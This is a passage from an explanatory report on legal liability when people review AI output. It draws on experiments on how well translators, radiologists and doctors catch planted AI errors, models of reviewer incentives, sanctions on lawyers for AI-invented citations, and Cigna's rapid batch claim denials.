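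In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and left most of the fault with the driver, McGee. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensatory damages from Tesla, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share was a third of the total compensatory damages of about $129 million because Florida generally applies several liability, which limits each party's liability to its share of fault. Under joint and several liability, the claimants could have sought the whole $129 million from Tesla.

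The verdict supports the idea that a court can hold a careless person responsible without excusing the developer. McGee had looked away from the road, as Rafaela Vasquez reportedly had in Tempe, and the jury still found Tesla partly to blame. But the verdict is weak evidence of how jurors would treat a hospital, because McGee drove his own car and no separate organisation had set his working conditions.

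Most of what Tesla owes does not depend on its share of fault. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, bringing the total to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises their objections that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry and that the punitive damages are excessive.

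The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also sided with Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That limit would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million and leave the jury's division of fault in place. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

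## Whether reviewers find the errors in AI output

Any rule that holds a reviewer fully or partly liable for a missed error assumes that a careful reviewer would have found it. Researchers can test this assumption by planting errors in AI output, giving it to people who do such work professionally, and measuring the share of planted errors they correct (the detection rate).

### Professional translators and planted errors

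In an experiment close to the leaflet case, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025, *QE4PE*) asked 24 professional translators to correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Each translator corrected about 8,700 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, with the original and the machine translation side by side. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, for example by changing numbers, removing negations and corrupting acronyms. The six translators who worked without aid corrected 44% of these errors, and the other 18, who saw doubtful passages highlighted, corrected a larger share.

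Four of the six unaided translators corrected a wrong number in one text, but only one corrected a pair of swapped numbers in another. Three of the six noticed a missing negation. The figures for single errors are rough because so few people took part. The translators also could not use their usual glossaries and spellcheckers.

These results count against Ansaldi's view that an elementary error suggests nobody checked the work properly. The translators were certainly working on the texts, because professional assessors found large improvements after editing. They still missed wrong numbers that anyone could have spotted by comparing two figures. Working quickly was not a sign of carelessness either, since the faster translators improved the texts about as much as the slower ones. A patient who proved only that the freelancer worked quickly would therefore have weak evidence of carelessness.

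Translators who work from scratch also make mistakes, so a hospital choosing between translation from scratch and post-editing needs to compare the finished texts. According to Sarti and colleagues, earlier research shows that post-editing makes translators more productive while preserving quality. But average quality can be high even when there are rare, dangerous errors. In their own experiment, overall quality scores were similar with and without highlights, although the highlights clearly affected how many planted errors the translators corrected.

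A better draft does not always produce a better final text. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared drafts from three translation systems, corrected by translators and by specialists in language technology. DeepL produced the best drafts, but after correction they scored slightly lower than Systran's. The translators' results were poorest when they started from the poorest drafts. Automatic quality scores showed very little improvement from the corrections, but they may understate it, since Sarti and colleagues found that such scores missed much of the improvement human assessors saw.

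### Radiologists and family doctors

Errors are harder for radiologists to find than for translators because the scan does not settle the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category for how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

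Experience helped more in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each assessed 20 scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm where there was none. On those scans, inexperienced readers correctly gave a rating of "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without AI and seven times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 both with and without AI.

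An AI can also mislead reviewers when it flags nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. The readers seem to have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

A good AI system can still help more patients than it harms, even if the radiologists who use it are poor at noticing its mistakes. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. But liability claims come from the mistakes, and better average results do not help a patient whose cancer both the system and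 the radiologist missed.

Family doctors often missed errors in a 2025 simulation of a task that is already common, reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 practising primary-care doctors reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot and one mistook a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug. Only one doctor caught all four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft without edits.

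Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Unlike the errors in the leaflet, these could not be found by comparing a draft with a correct original, so the doctors had to notice when a plausible reply was medically unsound.

### Checking current language models

In a more recent trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One of the two groups received ChatGPT advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used the advice and that the group given the errors reasoned significantly worse. According to the newsletter writer Patel, that group scored about 14 percentage points lower than the other group's 84.9%.

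Patel treats this as the effect of using AI, but both groups had access to it. The trial compared wrong advice with sound advice, so it does not show how the doctors would have done without AI. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than the baseline.

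Another common use of language models is drafting doctors' notes from recorded consultations. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected earlier results on how well people check medical documents. When researchers planted errors in notes, reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of them, whether the errors were false statements or omissions. In another study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists looking for missing words found 61.8% of them on average, with individual results ranging from 42% to 92%.

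Such a wide range complicates the standard of care. If ordinary competent reviewers miss half the errors, one missed error is weak evidence that a reviewer was careless. A court could instead decide that the whole profession takes too little care, as the American court did with the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. But it would need to know that a better method exists and how much it costs.

Human review can work very well on poor drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in the notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person checking such notes expects mistakes and soon finds some. Reviewers have much less reason to be suspicious of text from today's language models.

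### Why better systems are harder to check

Errors in better output are more fluent. Older translation systems often produced broken grammar, so readers could tell that something had gone wrong. A current system can give the wrong dose in a natural sentence. Errors are also rarer, so a reviewer who has just read 99 correct items has reason to expect the next to be correct. The patient-message simulation paper suggests that its doctors may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. If the remaining errors are scattered, a reviewer also cannot focus on a few error-prone kinds of sentence.

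*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) compared 28 Japanese students who corrected a translation from Google's neural system with 43 students who had corrected an older system's translation of the same text in 2014. The neural draft had 10 major errors, down from 31, but the students corrected a smaller share of them, 68% compared with 77.7%. The finished texts still improved, from an average of 6.9 major errors to 3.2. Students working with the neural draft estimated that post-editing took about 79% of the effort of translating from scratch, close to the 75% reported with the older system.

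Yamada studied students, and the systems are now long out of date. He also cites a 2017 study in which post-editing corrected 85% of the errors in a machine translation, though a relatively high number of errors in meaning remained. The professionals in the 2025 experiment corrected a far smaller share, but the errors in that experiment were planted and chosen to be critical, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

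The effect of rarity alone is less certain, because none of these experiments varied only the frequency of errors. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change their threshold when their reading list contains more cancers than usual. Most of the medical experiments used far more errors than a good system would make: 12 in 40 mammograms, four in 18 messages and three in six cases. If rarity reduces vigilance, reviewers could catch an even smaller share of errors in ordinary work. But participants in a simulation know that no patient will suffer, and people may check more carefully when they are accountable for the result.

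Reviewers may also lose skill through lack of practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop, so this is only an early sign that relying on a machine can weaken the ability to check it.

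A calculation shows what falling detection does to the number of errors that get through. If a system produces *N* items with an error rate *r*, and reviewers find a share *d* of the errors, the number they miss is

*N* × *r* × (1 − *d*).

If a system produces 10,000 items with an error rate of 1%, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they miss 40 out of 100. If a better system makes a tenth as many errors but reviewers catch only half as large a share, they miss 7 out of 10.

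| System | Errors made | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate, 60% detection | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.1% error rate, 30% detection | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The public is much safer with the better system. It would be safer even if reviewers found none of the system's ten errors, because they missed 40 before. A smaller improvement might not make the public safer. If errors fell only by half, to 50, and detection fell to 10%, reviewers would miss 45, which is more than before.

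Reviewers find 60 errors with the first system and three with the second. If each item takes a minute to check, that is one error about every three hours with the first and every 56 hours with the second. Review could still be worthwhile for dosage leaflets, though probably not for marketing brochures. If each error in a leaflet would cost a patient 100,000, finding three saves 30 per leaflet, well above the 4 that extra review time cost in the earlier example.

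### When the machine translates better than its reviewer

Poland's examination for sworn translators gives candidates four hours to translate four texts, about 7,000 characters in all, without a computer. An AI system needs a few minutes to translate that much. Its translation of one text from the English examination was more accurate in language and content than the work of many candidates, and examiners would very probably have passed it. The comparison covered only one text in one language, and the examination also has an oral part. It was also made with candidates, some of whom fail, rather than practising sworn translators.

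Ziobro (2026), in *Quality and usability of free online machine translation tools*, asked six professional translators to correct an English legal text that DeepL and ChatGPT had translated into Polish. She concluded that the translations tended not to be good enough for legal texts, mainly because of terminology, style and phrases translated too literally. She tested only free versions, and paid or newer systems may do better.

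The examination result still weakens the common assumption that a qualified reviewer who signs off on a machine's draft can improve it. If a machine can pass the same written test, the qualification alone no longer shows that the reviewer can improve the draft.

A reviewer who translates worse than the machine can still be useful, because checking often takes less skill than translating. Someone who could never translate the whole leaflet well can still notice that "2.5" has become "25". A reviewer may also know something the machine does not, such as which of two similar medicines the hospital uses. The reviewer and the machine also make different mistakes, so a disagreement between them can reveal an error in either version.

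A weaker reviewer may "correct" text that was already right. If the reviewers in the calculation wrongly change one in every 200 correct items, they introduce about 50 errors. They find 60 errors in the first system's output, so it improves slightly, but only three in the better system's output, which ends up much worse. A hospital could limit this risk by asking reviewers to check doses, names and omissions, and to query other passages instead of rewriting them.

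Doctors have also gained little from an AI model that outperformed them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez summarises, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. A liability rule that punishes reviewers only for accepting wrong output would not discourage this.

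### Highlighted passages

Highlights are among the few aids that researchers have tested on professional translators. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, 18 translators each worked with one of three kinds of highlights. They corrected 63% of the planted errors when the highlights marked passages that earlier human editors had changed, 60% when a program trained to predict errors chose the highlights, and 60% when the highlights marked words where the translation system's uncertainty was high. Translators without highlights corrected 44%.

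The third version highlighted every planted error, but the translators still left 40% of them uncorrected. It also highlighted 16% to 20% of the text, most of which the translators left unchanged. Several participants called the highlights distracting or not accurate enough to rely on. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results suggest the opposite. The highlights did not consistently make the work faster.

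A missing highlight may make reviewers more likely to overlook an error, as missing AI prompts did with the breast-screening readers. All six unaided translators removed a planted addition, but only three of the six did so when they used the trained program, which had not marked it. A difference of three people is too small to establish a pattern, but a hospital that introduces highlights should still plant some errors in unhighlighted text when it tests its reviewers.

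### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each find 60% of the errors and their misses are independent, 100 errors fall to 40 after the first review and 16 after the second. But real reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. All six unaided translators left the same three wrong acronyms uncorrected, so all six could have reviewed the text in turn without catching them. A second reviewer helps most if they have different expertise or do not know what the first decided. Even with two trained readers, standard double reading in the Swedish trial detected only 73.8% of cancers, compared with 80.5% for AI-supported reading.

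The second reviewer could also be another AI system, but these vary so much in quality that a buyer could pay for one that finds almost no errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers with planted errors. On astrophysics papers, the best system found about 70% of the errors, while two systems built for reviewing found less than 3%. The best systems also found more than half of the subtlest errors.

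AI checkers are particularly bad at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues removed single facts from medical notes and asked language models to compare the notes with transcripts of the consultations. The models were fairly good at noticing false additions and changes, but flagged notes with omissions hardly more often than complete ones. They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method found 24.6% of omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another found 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

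When it checked notes from products in actual use, the second version raised an alarm on 44% of those in which a panel had found no error. Some of these alarms may have been justified, because the panel could have missed errors. A reviewer who faced so many alarms would still have trouble deciding which to take seriously.

Human reviewers could use the same method. For the leaflet, the freelancer would first list every dose, time and warning in the original, then tick each one off in the translation. This is slower than reading, but it replaces the vague question of whether anything is wrong with a series of comparisons, and it leaves a record of them.

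### Working first and seeing explanations

Reviewers can avoid some of the AI's influence by deciding for themselves before they see its answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance, but gives no figure. The method is slow, because a translator would have to translate the whole text before opening the AI's draft. A faster compromise is to translate only the passages where an error would do the most harm, which in a discharge leaflet might be the three or four sentences about medicines.

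AI explanations have a poorer record of helping reviewers find errors. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a misleading answer from a language model often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, though the estimates are very imprecise.

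Making corrections easy may help more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. The deployer usually controls how much effort a correction takes. If the freelancer can approve a leaflet with one click but has to complete a form to change a dose, the hospital has made it easier to approve a wrong dose than to correct it.

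## Whether personal liability makes reviewers check more carefully

Even an error that is easy to correct gets through if the reviewer never looks for it. Supporters of signer liability expect the threat of a loss to make reviewers look. A reviewer who cares only about cost will check an item if

*c* < *r* × *d* × *L*,

where *c* is the cost of the check, *r* is the chance that the item contains a harmful error, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, and *L* is the loss the reviewer would otherwise bear.

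Suppose a proper check of one leaflet takes the freelancer time worth 2 and finds 60% of harmful errors. The freelancer can lose at most 20,000. If one leaflet in 1,000 contains a harmful error, a check saves the freelancer 12 on average, so they check. If only one in 10,000 does, a check saves them 1.20, which is less than their time is worth, so they sign without checking. But patients lose 100,000 from each error, so the same check would prevent an average loss of 6, three times the value of the freelancer's time.

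| Leaflets with a harmful error | Average saving to the freelancer | Average loss prevented | Does the freelancer check? | Is a check worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.20 | 6 | No | Yes |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.24 | 1.20 | No | No |

The freelancer stops checking when errors become rarer than one in 6,000, although a check is worth its cost until they are rarer than one in 30,000. A steadily improving translation system will at some point have an error rate between those two rates. Higher damages would not change the freelancer's decision at that point, because the freelancer cannot lose more than they own.

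The calculation assumes that every injured patient sues and wins. If only one in ten does, a check saves the freelancer just 1.20 even when one leaflet in 1,000 is wrong, so they sign without checking. It also assumes that the freelancer knows the error rate, which few reviewers do.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. A freelancer who checks carefully but still misses the error may owe nothing in negligence, so a check could remove all of their expected liability instead of 60% of it. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the check would then save 2, the same as it costs. Reviewers may also check because they could lose clients or a licence, or because they do not want to hurt anyone.

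### A model with a developer in it

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), a University of Barcelona working paper, also models the developer's decisions. In the model, a decision-maker such as a doctor or engineer chooses between a safe action and a risky one that has a higher payoff but may harm other people. An AI system recommends one of the two. Its recommendation is right unless the system is hallucinating, in which case it is no better than a coin toss. The decision-maker can pay for a check that detects some hallucinations and never mistakes sound information for a hallucination.

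If the risky action causes harm, the decision-maker loses reputation no matter who pays the damages. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the decision-maker cannot see how much it has spent. Both can afford to pay for all the harm.

A decision-maker who is liable for the harm checks the system's information if, and only if, the total benefit to everyone exceeds the cost of checking. In the paper's numerical example, the risky action yields a benefit of 4, but has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20 to others and a reputational loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and detects 80% of hallucinations. For these values, the paper's formulas imply that the decision-maker ignores the system if its information is sound less than about 14% of the time, checks its favourable recommendations between 14% and 89%, and follows them unchecked above 89%. If the developer is liable instead,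 the same decision-maker never checks.

The freelancer can pay only a fifth of the patient's loss. A decision-maker in that position would not check a favourable recommendation either. They could lose 4 in damages and 4 in reputation, and a 30% chance of losing 8 is an expected loss of 2.4. The risky action would gain them 4, so they would take it whatever the check revealed.

Making the decision-maker liable also leads the developer to spend nothing on improving the system, because the developer pays no damages and cannot charge more for accuracy that buyers cannot see. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that this rule can be the best one only if it makes people check and the system is good enough to use but not good enough to trust unchecked. Beyond a certain level of accuracy, developer liability is always better. Splitting the loss is a compromise, since a larger share for the decision-maker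 encourages checking but weakens the developer's reason to invest. If buyers could see how accurate the system was, making the decision-maker liable would lead both parties to act efficiently.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the developer liable if the decision-maker checked, and the decision-maker liable if they didn't. This leads to more checking than is worthwhile, because checking protects the decision-maker from liability. If a court can verify that a check took place but not what it found, someone with little reputation to lose may check, discover the hallucination and follow the AI's recommendation anyway. Rewarding proof of checking could therefore produce a new kind of nominal review.

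The decision-makers in the model calculate every probability correctly. The translators who overlooked wrong numbers and the radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions had the text or the scan in front of them, so the effort of checking does not explain their mistakes.

### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have tested whether people rely less on a machine when they have to answer for the result. Much of this work began with a simulated flight task, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to events. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

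The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall.

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported that a sense of accountability could reduce automation bias. In a 2000 follow-up, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what participants were accountable for. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. An agency that tracks only how many words post-editors process per hour makes them accountable for speed rather than accuracy, which gives them no reason to compare doses.

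The result was weaker with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often, but this could be because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. The same may be true of lawyers and doctors who have known since training that they are responsible for what they sign.

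*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that some automation bias in experiments comes from participants having nothing at stake. Of the experiments it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where workers earn more by finishing quickly. The four that found no bias had all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. However, experts also know more, so the comparison cannot separate motivation from skill. Wrong suggestions also misled the radiologists reading mammograms, who were experts on a familiar task.

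Few researchers have studied accountability with modern AI systems. In a thesis, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on how accountability works when people deal with automation. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) studied 40 people who worked alongside an AI system and found that accountability increased how much they shared with it, which is a matter of cooperation more than of finding errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other things.

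Liability also differs from accountability in a laboratory. Participants expect somebody to look at their work soon, whether or not it contains a mistake. A translator who signs a leaflet will probably never hear about an error, or may hear about it only years later. The experiments are therefore better evidence for regular checks by a supervisor than for the threat of a lawsuit.

### Lawyers and invented citations

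Lawyers offer the clearest test outside the laboratory, because Rule 11 and similar rules make the signer responsible and anyone can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. Since April 2025, the French researcher Damien Charlotin has collected court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal documents, mostly invented citations.

The database of AI hallucinations in legal filings contained 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025), 719 by mid-December (Social Science Space) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The barrister Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases for the UK alone in October.

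The growth has recently slowed. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. Some of the drop may be due to a delay in finding decisions, and later additions could raise the recent figures. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters.

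The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Most of these (885) involved people representing themselves, and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Penalties for lawyers are usually small. Only 158 of the 587 entries gave a sum of more than one dollar, and the median of those, including legal costs as well as fines, was $3,000. Professional sanctions appeared in 116 entries. Suppose that looking up every case in a brief takes an hour worth $300. A $3,000 penalty justifies that hour only if an unchecked brief has more than a 10% chance of being penalized. Lawyers who worry about their reputation have more to lose, but the typical penalty on its own is a weak reason to check.

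The largest American sum was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left in the legal claims that relied on them, which the court called a cover-up. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay Ontario's legal regulator $31,150 in costs. An expert told Law Times that no Canadian court or tribunal had ordered more (*Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO*, 2026).

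Some judges have concluded that fines are not enough. In the Alabama case *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco reasoned that cases like it would be rarer if fines and public embarrassment deterred lawyers. She reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A Massachusetts federal judge barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

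A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the lawyer also had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. Ending a case to make lawyers more careful can punish a client who did nothing wrong.

Much of the punishment is for what lawyers do after somebody finds the error. The court in *Fletcher v. Experian* wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming, and the court in *Lnu* made a similar remark. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to admit errors quickly but less reason to check beforehand, because a lawyer who plans to apologise can expect a smaller penalty.

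### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

Even a leading law firm with formal safeguards can file invented citations. On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the New York bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code and contained several inaccurate citations. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors.

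Nine days after the filing, Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn to apologise for its AI-generated errors. Wilbur (2026) calls the letter a rare public admission by one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms (*Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). Dietderich wrote that the firm had comprehensive policies and training on AI (Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). The firm admitted that its standard review process had missed the errors (Bar and Bench, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*).

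Lack of money cannot explain this failure, as it might a freelancer's, because the firm could pay any likely penalty. It also had a valuable reputation to protect and knew who would be responsible. The motion was urgent, which may have left less time for checking. The firm later re-read all its other filings in the case and found no more errors it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). So it was able to check thoroughly, but did so only after its opponent had found the problem.

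One filing is little evidence of how often such firms fail to check, because nobody reports the motions in which a lawyer found the fake case in time. It does suggest that liability works better for lawyers than it would for translators, because lawyers face opponents who are paid to look for their mistakes, while a patient who receives a wrong dosage instruction has nobody looking for errors in the translation.

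### What the number of cases can prove

The rising number of cases does not prove that sanctions fail, contrary to Judge Manasco's reasoning, because more lawyers now use AI and fake citations have become easier to find. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking citations, and Charlotin has built an automated checker based on his database.

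Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year. If 1% contain a fake case and courts notice a fifth of those, the database gains 200 entries. The next year, lawyers check more carefully, and only 0.5% of their 400,000 AI-assisted briefs contain a fake case, but courts notice two-fifths of those. The database then gains 800 entries, four times as many as the year before, even though the error rate has halved.

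The database does not record lawyers who checked their work carefully. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the public learns of a careless lawyer's fake citation only if somebody catches it and the court reports it. Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

For the same reasons, the recent decline does not prove that sanctions work. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools, which produce fewer fake cases for lawyers to catch. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. The UNC Law Library distinguishes fake cases and quotations from trickier errors, which misstate what a real case decided. A judge's clerk can identify a fake case with a quick search, but has to read a real case to see that the brief misrepresents it.

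People who represent themselves provide a rough comparison with lawyers, because they can face fines but have no licence to lose. If the threat to a licence made lawyers much more careful over time, lawyers' share of cases should fall. It was about 40% of American cases in early June 2026 and still about 40% in October. But four months is a short period, and a proper comparison would also require the number of AI-assisted documents each group filed. A better test would compare similar courts before and after only some of them raised penalties, and check a random sample of briefs from each for fake citations.

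### Overruling correct output and refusing to use AI

Liability can also make reviewers cautious in ways that harm the people they serve. Suppose a doctor expects to lose 20,000 for accepting a wrong AI diagnosis but only 1,000 for overruling a correct one, because the second mistake is harder to prove. The doctor minimises their own expected loss by overruling the AI whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 5%. But if either mistake would cost the patient 100,000, the patient is better off if the doctor overrules the AI only when that chance exceeds 50%. When the chance is between 5% and 50%, the doctor protects themselves by rejecting a diagnosis that is probably right.

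Whether doctors face this pressure depends on how courts treat the two mistakes. In the experiment on missed brain bleeds, mock jurors were harshest on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI finding. A radiologist who expected that reaction would have a reason to accept the AI's finding even when they doubted it. In either case, the doctor is guided by which mistake is easier to defend rather than which diagnosis is more likely to be correct.

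Some professionals may avoid AI altogether. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla cite research in which people penalised algorithms more than humans for errors. They designed an experiment to test whether a good but imperfect record does less to win people's trust in an algorithm when they are more accountable for the decision. In the Barcelona model, a decision-maker with a lot of reputation at stake may also reject a useful system when the developer is liable, because they know they will not bother to check it. Making the decision-maker liable could then increase the use of AI by giving them enough reason to check.

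Refusing to use a good AI tool leads to worse results. For example, a breast-screening clinic that refused the AI system from the Swedish trial would probably find fewer cancers. There is little sign so far that lawyers are widely refusing AI, since many summer associates use it despite the sanctions.

Strict liability could also change who is willing to review. Suppose one leaflet in 1,000 contains a harmful error. A freelancer with 20,000 in assets who spends 2 checking each leaflet still expects to lose 8 per leaflet to errors the check misses, so they would need to charge at least 10. A freelancer with only 2,000 in assets would do better to sign without checking, because their expected loss is just 2 per leaflet, and they could charge far less. A hospital that chose reviewers by price would hire the second freelancer. Under negligence, the first freelancer could charge as little as 2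 if careful work protected them from liability, so the careless reviewer would no longer be cheaper.

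## What required human review has looked like in practice

Some organisations have already accepted very quick review. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told the reporters that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records.

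### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compares each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which it covers a given test. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes into a batch that a doctor signs electronically. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Another doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take the doctors about 100 hours in total, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

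The system made small claims worth rejecting. Having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often paid for cheap tests instead. In 2014, it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would then deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. It also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

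One patient, Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

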